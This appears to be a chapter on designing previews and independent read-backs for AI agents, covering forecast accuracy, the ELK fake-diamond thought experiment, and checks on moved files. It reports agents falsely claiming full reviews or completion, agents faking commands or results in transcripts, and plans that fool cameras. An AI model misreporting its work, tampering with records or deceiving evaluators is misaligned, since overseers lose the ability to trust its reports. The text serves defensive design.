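The benefit of a forecast can also depend on how it is presented. In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this by keeping the candidate actions and predictions the same while varying how the evaluating model received them. They also trained a model to rank actions without predicting any screens. This improved success on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, by 5.8 to 16.4 percentage points and beat the method that used predicted screens.

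These results concern agents choosing their own actions, so a preview may still help a person who has to approve an action. But the results show that an accurate preview isn't enough, because the reader also has to judge whether the predicted result is the one they wanted.

A capable agent may also make poor forecasts. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict what would happen next in text-based household tasks. For comparison, they trained another copy on actions paired with the real outcomes of other actions.

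| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% |
| True outcomes | 57% | 37% |
| Mismatched outcomes | 27% | 35% |

The copy trained on mismatched outcomes predicted much worse than the untrained model but completed three times as many tasks. A good record of completing tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent's previews are accurate. Designers need to save the previews and count how often they come true, since few published tests do this. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 benchmarks and found only five that explicitly assess whether an agent can anticipate the effects of its actions.

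### A perfect picture of a missing diamond

A preview can also correctly predict sensor readings that misrepresent the world. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan. A search then selects the plan whose predicted images look best to people, but some plans would interfere with the cameras.

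In the usual version of the thought experiment, the cameras guard a diamond in a vault.

| What happens under the plan | Actual state | Predicted image |
|---|---|---|
| The vault stays locked | Diamond safe | Diamond on its stand |
| A thief takes the diamond | Diamond gone | Empty stand |
| A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | Diamond gone | Diamond on its stand |

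All three images correctly predict what the camera will show. A person checking them would reject the empty stand but couldn't distinguish the locked vault from the photograph. The image is the same in both cases, like the dark light at Three Mile Island, so even a sharper version would provide no evidence of which one is real.

The search makes this worse. Suppose it covers 10,000 plans, of which 20 protect the diamond and 5 fake the image (illustrative figures). Only one plan in 2,000 is a fake, but if the system picks at random from the 25 plans that produce a perfect image, the chance of a fake is 20%. Adding a scale under the diamond would rule out some fakes, but a powerful enough search might find a plan that also keeps the scale's reading normal.

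To predict the image correctly, the system may have to represent that a photograph is blocking the camera. Christiano and colleagues wanted a way to make it report such facts. One approach is to train it on questions whose answers people know, but it could then learn either to report what it represents or to predict what a person would conclude from the images. Both methods give the same answers in training and differ only when the images fool people.

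The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*, which describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a later post that ARC presented as an informal account of research in progress, explores another approach: detecting when the system predicts a normal image for an abnormal reason.

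The thought experiment concerns AI systems powerful enough to find plans that fool people, but the same problem can arise in an ordinary spreadsheet. Suppose a total shows an error and an agent offers to fix it. The agent could repair the formula or type 1,250 over it, and the predicted screenshot would show 1,250 either way. When the figures change next month, the total will update only if the agent repaired the formula. A preview that also showed the cell's contents would let the user see the difference before approving the change.

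### When people approve a plan

People don't always examine an agent's plan closely enough to catch such problems. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied 248 people using AI agents for everyday tasks such as planning an itinerary or making a currency transaction. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote a list of steps that users could edit, then converted the steps into actions and carried them out one at a time in a simulated environment. The agents could work well when the plan was good and users were involved as needed during execution, but users easily and wrongly trusted plans that seemed plausible.

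The list of steps in a preview shows what the agent proposes to do, but not necessarily what it assumes or expects to happen. A user might approve "pay the electricity bill" without knowing which account the money will come from. The agent chooses the account later, when it converts the step into an action, so the user's approval doesn't cover that choice.

Current agents are much more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo and presumably write better plans. But as errors become rarer, looking for them becomes harder to justify. If one preview in 200 is wrong and a careful check takes two minutes (illustrative figures), a user would spend 6 hours and 40 minutes on checks for every wrong preview, and few people would keep that up. It makes more sense to ask users for careful approval only when an action is hard to undo, and to let software check the rest.

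### What to put in the preview

The preview for the shared folder could separate what the agent measured from what it assumed and predicted.

| Item | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The folder has 120 files, 45 of them more than two years old | Measured | Folder list read at 9:00 |
| Nobody needs the 45 files | Assumed | Not checked |
| Delete the 45 files on the attached list | Proposed | The exact command |
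| 75 files will remain | Predicted | The folder list, if nothing changes |
| Whether deleted files can be restored | Unknown | Server settings not read |
| Whether other documents link to them | Unknown | No access to the other folders |

The labels work like a quality flag on a sensor reading. They also show the manager what to do next, which is to ask an administrator to find out whether the server keeps deleted files and to ask colleagues whether they need any of the files.

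The designer should include the unknowns that could change the user's decision, starting with any that affect whether the action can be undone. Listing every unknown would bury the important ones, because an agent could mention power failures and software bugs in every preview. It may also help to show an alternative, such as moving the files to an archive, so that the manager can compare it with deletion.

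As with the Royal Majesty's position, the time on the preview should be that of the last real reading. If other people change the folder at random times, the chance that the reading is out of date is:

*chance of a change = 1 − e^(−age of the reading ÷ average time between changes)*

If someone changes the folder every four hours on average, a 40-minute-old list has about a 15% chance of being out of date, compared with about 0.03% for a five-second-old list. So the software should read the folder again when the manager clicks "Approve". If the files to delete have changed, it should cancel the approval and show a new preview. Files could still change between that second reading and the deletion, but some storage systems can reject a command if the file has changed since the program last read it.

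Finally, the preview should state an expected result that someone can check. "The folder will be tidy" is too vague. "The folder will contain 75 files" is better, but it would also be true if the agent deleted the wrong 45 files. A list of the files that should remain would expose that mistake.

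## Reading back the result after an AI agent acts

A preview can list the files that should remain in a folder after an agent deletes the rest, but someone still has to look in the folder afterwards. A *read-back* is a fresh reading of the actual result after an action, taken from a source other than the actor's own account. An AI agent's account is its *completion report*, the message that states what it has done. People are tempted to skip the read-back because the report arrives unprompted and usually sounds final.

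### What a completion report is based on

An agent's software keeps a *transcript* of the commands the agent has issued and the output it has received. A language model writes the completion report from this transcript. The sentence "All files moved" may be based on a listing of the new folder made after the move, or only on the command to move the files. In the second case, the report is like the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island, which showed the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

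*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent rebuilt a plugin, tested it with a stand-in for the program it belonged to, and assured the user that it would start without hanging. When the user tried the plugin in the real program, it hung. The agent had never tested it there, so its transcript contained no sign of the failure.

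In the other case, an agent released a fix for a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but the result already in the agent's records listed an older version of the software, which was evidence against the report.

A reviewer can catch the mistake about the live service by comparing the report with the transcript. For the plugin, the same comparison would reveal a missing test, but the reviewer would have to start the real program to find out that the plugin didn't work.

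### How often agents misreport their work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five file-review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security problems. Each task's files fit within every model's memory limit. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's transcript. Another AI model then compared the agent's report with the list of files the agent had covered.

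| Outcome | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs | Share of the 774 incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Missed a file and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Missed a file and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Missed a file and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

The last two columns use different denominators. A false claim of a full review ended 35.9% of all runs and 52.8% of the runs in which the agent missed something. For a user who has just received a report claiming a full review, the relevant figure is the share of such claims that are false. The claim could have been true in at most 366 runs, so at least 409 of the 775 claims, or about 53%, were false (the closeness to 52.8% is a coincidence). The choice of column can also reverse a comparison between models. Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed a full review in 48% of all its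 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 39%, but among incomplete runs the figures were 64% for Sonnet and 74% for Fable. Fable's overall rate was lower because it missed files less often.

These false claims hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users at least knew the review was incomplete.

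The rates probably don't carry over to simpler jobs. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because smaller collections of files didn't reliably produce false claims. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. They suspect that training rewards agents for appearing to finish, but they didn't test this.

Yang and colleagues instead sampled 435 reports from recorded sessions of ordinary work between developers and coding agents. At least one false or unsupported claim appeared in 162 of the reports (37%). The developers had chosen to share their sessions and worked on public projects, so the rate might differ at companies with private code.

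In the same study, overstated success made up 69% of 339 bad claims. The sample included only claims where a user had objected and the agent had then admitted the problem, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents overstate their success.

### Progress reports during a task

Some agent programs rely on the model's progress reports to tell whether a task is finished. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested such reports on simulated customer-service tasks for a phone company. The model had to end each message to the customer with a tag for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The researchers determined the correct tag from the state of the simulated system, without looking at the model's answer.

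| Model | Correct before acting | Correct partway through | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48% |

Astra wrapped its tags in extra formatting, which the researchers removed before calculating these scores. Under the original rules, Astra scored zero at every stage, so a program expecting the exact format would have received no usable reports.

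GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 would have seemed fairly reliable in a test that checked only the start and end of a task. Five of the models did worst partway through, and most of their wrong tags at that point were for a stage before the agent had changed anything. This error is less cautious than it sounds, because a program that treats an action as not yet done may repeat it, which is harmless for a file listing but expensive for a payment.

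In a separate scripted test, Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6% to 64% across nine models, although the task was just as unfinished as before. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that their own part was over, but the person waiting for the result needs to know whether the whole task is done.

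Wang and colleagues recommend checking a progress report against the state of the task wherever an independent record of that state exists.

### What users notice

Users post about false reports too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described a failure in how an agent had handled its work. These posts contained 6,623 separate failures in 23 categories. In 10.3% of the failures, the agent misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but reported changing it.

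The 10.3% is a share of complaints, and nobody knows how many successful tasks went unmentioned. A category's share of complaints is also a poor guide to how common that failure is. When the researchers described each category to 73 experienced users, how often those users had encountered a failure was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

The same users generally rated more serious failures as harder to notice, and they rated misreported actions as fairly serious and fairly hard to notice. People can complain only about the false reports they catch, so complaints on Reddit probably understate how often false reports occur. One participant had stopped trusting an agent's summaries and routinely reviewed the actual changes before accepting them.

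### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta lost files when an AI agent relied on a folder it had failed to create. He described the incident online, as anuraag2601, in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. Gemini CLI is a Google agent that runs commands on the user's computer to carry out tasks. Gupta, who isn't a developer according to the technology news site Slashdot, had asked it to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder.

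1. The agent ran a command to create the folder. The command failed, and the agent didn't notice.
2. It moved the files to where the folder should have been and took the moves as successful.
3. Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop and couldn't find it.
4. The agent searched for the files and tried to reverse the moves, without success.

The moves overwrote all but one of the files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. This can happen when the destination folder doesn't exist. Some commands then rename each file to the folder's name, so each later file can replace the one before it.

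The agent eventually wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently". If so, its transcript may have held nothing to contradict its belief that the folder existed, and it needed to check the disk. It also wrote that the files had gone to "an unknown location", but according to the incident record they were overwritten, so an agent's account of its own error should also be treated as an estimate until somebody checks it.

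### Moving 1,200 files

Suppose an agent has to move 1,200 files from a folder called Projects to a new folder on a network drive. At 2:00 p.m. it shows this preview, with the reading that would confirm each line.

| Line of the preview | Source | Age at 2:00 p.m. | Reading that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects contains 1,200 files | Folder listing | 10 minutes | List Projects again just before the move |
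| The drive has enough room | Last night's storage report | 14 hours | Read the drive's free space |
| A folder called Archive will exist | Forecast from the create command | No reading yet | List the drive after the command |
| Archive will contain the 1,200 files, unchanged | Forecast from the move commands | No reading yet | Compare names and contents with the originals |
| Projects will be empty | Forecast from the move commands | No reading yet | List Projects after the move |

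The manager approves the move. A brief network fault then stops the drive from creating the Archive folder, and the agent carries on. If its move command replaces existing files without asking, the first file is saved as "Archive", the second replaces it, and so on. The preview was wrong because the action executed differently from its description, which is one of the four sources of error in a preview. The damage depends on when somebody first looks at the drive.

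| First look at the drive | What it shows | Files lost |
|---|---|---|
| After the create command | No folder called Archive | 0 |
| After the first move | Archive is a file | 0 |
| After 100 moves | One file instead of 100 | 99 |
| After all 1,200 moves | One file instead of 1,200 | 1,199 |

Running a listing before the first move takes less than a second and prevents the whole loss, while running it at the end only shows how much was lost. Designers should therefore add a check wherever a step depends on the previous one, and make the software stop if the check fails.

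It also matters which location the read-back checks. After this failed move, Projects is empty, as the preview predicted, so a read-back that checked only Projects would pass.

Other precautions would limit the damage without a read-back. Many move commands have a setting that prevents overwriting, which would have stopped the agent at the second file. But that setting wouldn't detect a damaged copy. A safer sequence is to copy all the files, compare the copies with the originals, and delete the originals last. This temporarily needs space for two sets of files, but every step before the deletion is easy to undo.

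### Counts, checksums and samples

Once the files are in Archive, software can count them in about a second. The count reveals even one missing file, unless another file has been added that makes up the number. Comparing the names with the original list reveals the missing file even then. Neither check reveals a file that arrived damaged or cut short.

A *checksum* is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If the contents change, the code almost certainly changes too. The software has to calculate checksums for the originals before they are deleted, because afterwards it has nothing to compare the copies with. Calculating a checksum means reading every byte of the file. If the files average 50 megabytes and the drive reads 200 megabytes a second (illustrative figures), one pass takes five minutes, or ten for both sets of files if the software reads them in sequence.

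A random sample is cheaper. Roughly:

*chance of finding at least one missing file = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)*

If 5% of the files are missing, 30 checks have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of finding at least one missing file. The table gives the chances for the 1,200 files.

| Files missing | 30 random checks | 100 random checks | Full comparison of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (5%) | 79% | 99.5% | 100% |
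| 12 (1%) | 26% | 65% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 8.3% | 100% |

Sampling works well for large failures. If the agent had lost 1,199 files, a single random check would almost certainly reveal it. But one missing contract would probably go unnoticed, and even 30 successful checks in a row can't rule out that up to about 9% of the files are missing.

The sample has to come from the original list, because 30 files picked from Archive can't include any that are missing from it.

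With only 1,200 files, a computer can compare every name and checksum, so there is little reason to sample them. Sampling makes more sense for checks that need a person, such as opening drawings to see whether they still display properly.

### Who should take the reading

An ordinary script is better than an AI model for checking the archive, because the expected result is exact and the script makes the same comparison every time. The script should run even if the agent doesn't call it. A person can still help by judging results that are hard to define in advance and deciding what to do when a check fails.

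Asking the agent to review its own work reduces false reports, but not enough. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, monitored the internal activity of three small open models for signs that a false report was likely. When the risk was high, the software prompted the agent to compare its claims with its records. This reduced false reports of completion by 41% on average.

Adding agents doesn't remove the problem either. In another experiment by Smyth and colleagues, six models had to pass parts of the review to *subagents*, helper agents that report back to the main one. More reviews then covered every file, but at least 83% of each model's incomplete reviews still hid the gap or claimed that there wasn't one.

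A second model that audits the report can catch many contradictions. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim against the agent's records. It caught 87% of the claims that the researchers had labeled as false or unsupported, and 91% of its warnings were right. But it reads the same records as the agent, so it can't detect that a folder is missing if the records don't show it.

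An agent may also be able to alter those records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked commands or results. Most agents moving files have no reason to do this, but a read-back shouldn't depend on a record the agent can edit. The archive script should have its own login and read the drive directly. The original file list and checksums should be stored where the agent can't change them.

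Independent readings take computer time, add delay, and produce some false alarms. If a colleague saves a new file in Archive during the move, the count will be 1,201 and someone will have to find out why. Missed errors also take up time. In the cases Yang and colleagues followed, dealing with a bad claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, although half the cases took less than six minutes. These figures leave out the time users spent thinking and typing, and any errors nobody noticed.

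A comparison covers only the files checked. Even if all 1,200 checksums match, a report elsewhere may still link to the old location, or a program that runs on the first of the month may look for its data in Projects. Some problems take weeks to appear, so the originals may be worth keeping for a month. The comparison also can't show whether moving the files was a good idea.

### Keeping or reversing each step

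Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Restore*, built an agent that combines forecasts, read-backs and reversals. It repairs photographs with several kinds of damage, choosing among 33 tools such as haze and rain removers. The work goes in a loop:

1. A world model predicts what each suitable tool would do to the image, including the chance that it would make the image worse.
2. The agent runs the tool with the best forecast.
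3. A separately trained model, the verifier, examines the real output and either keeps it or restores the previous image.
4. The agent plans its next step from the image it now has, rather than from the forecast.

In one example, a photograph had haze and rain. The verifier rejected the first haze remover's result, so the agent went back to the original image and tried another. The verifier kept that result, and a third tool then removed the rain.

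The researchers compared the system with a trial-and-error method that used the same verifier, testing both on 160 damaged images. Forecasting cut the average number of tool runs per image from 2.97 to 1.71, and rejected results from 2.36 to 0.86. Both methods had accurate information about the damage in each image, which an agent in normal use would have to estimate, so the savings may be smaller in practice.

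The verifier still let some bad results through, and 14.4% of the final images were worse by the researchers' measure. In a different test on the same images, the world model chose one tool per image without a verifier, and 42.5% of its choices did harm. The gap isn't a clean measure of the verifier's value, because the tests used different sets of tool results and the full system could try again or leave an image alone. But it suggests that relying on the forecast without reading back the result would have been much riskier.

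The verifier's task is harder than the archive script's because it has to judge an image without the undamaged original, while the script has an exact list and exact checksums to check against. Both benefit when changes are easy to undo, since the software only has to keep the previous version until the check passes.

Undoing an action can also fail, as Gupta found, so it needs a read-back too. If the agent restores the files to Projects, the script should compare them with the original list before anyone deletes the copies in Archive.

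Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. A refund can return a customer's payment, but it can't undo the days they went without the money. Most of the checking for such actions has to happen before the agent acts. Suppose an agent has to email 1,200 customers about a price change. It could hold the messages in an outbox for ten minutes while a script compares every address, name and price with the customer database. The software could then send ten messages and wait for a person to check what arrived before releasing the other 1,190. If the price is wrong in a way the script can't detect, only ten customers will need a correction.
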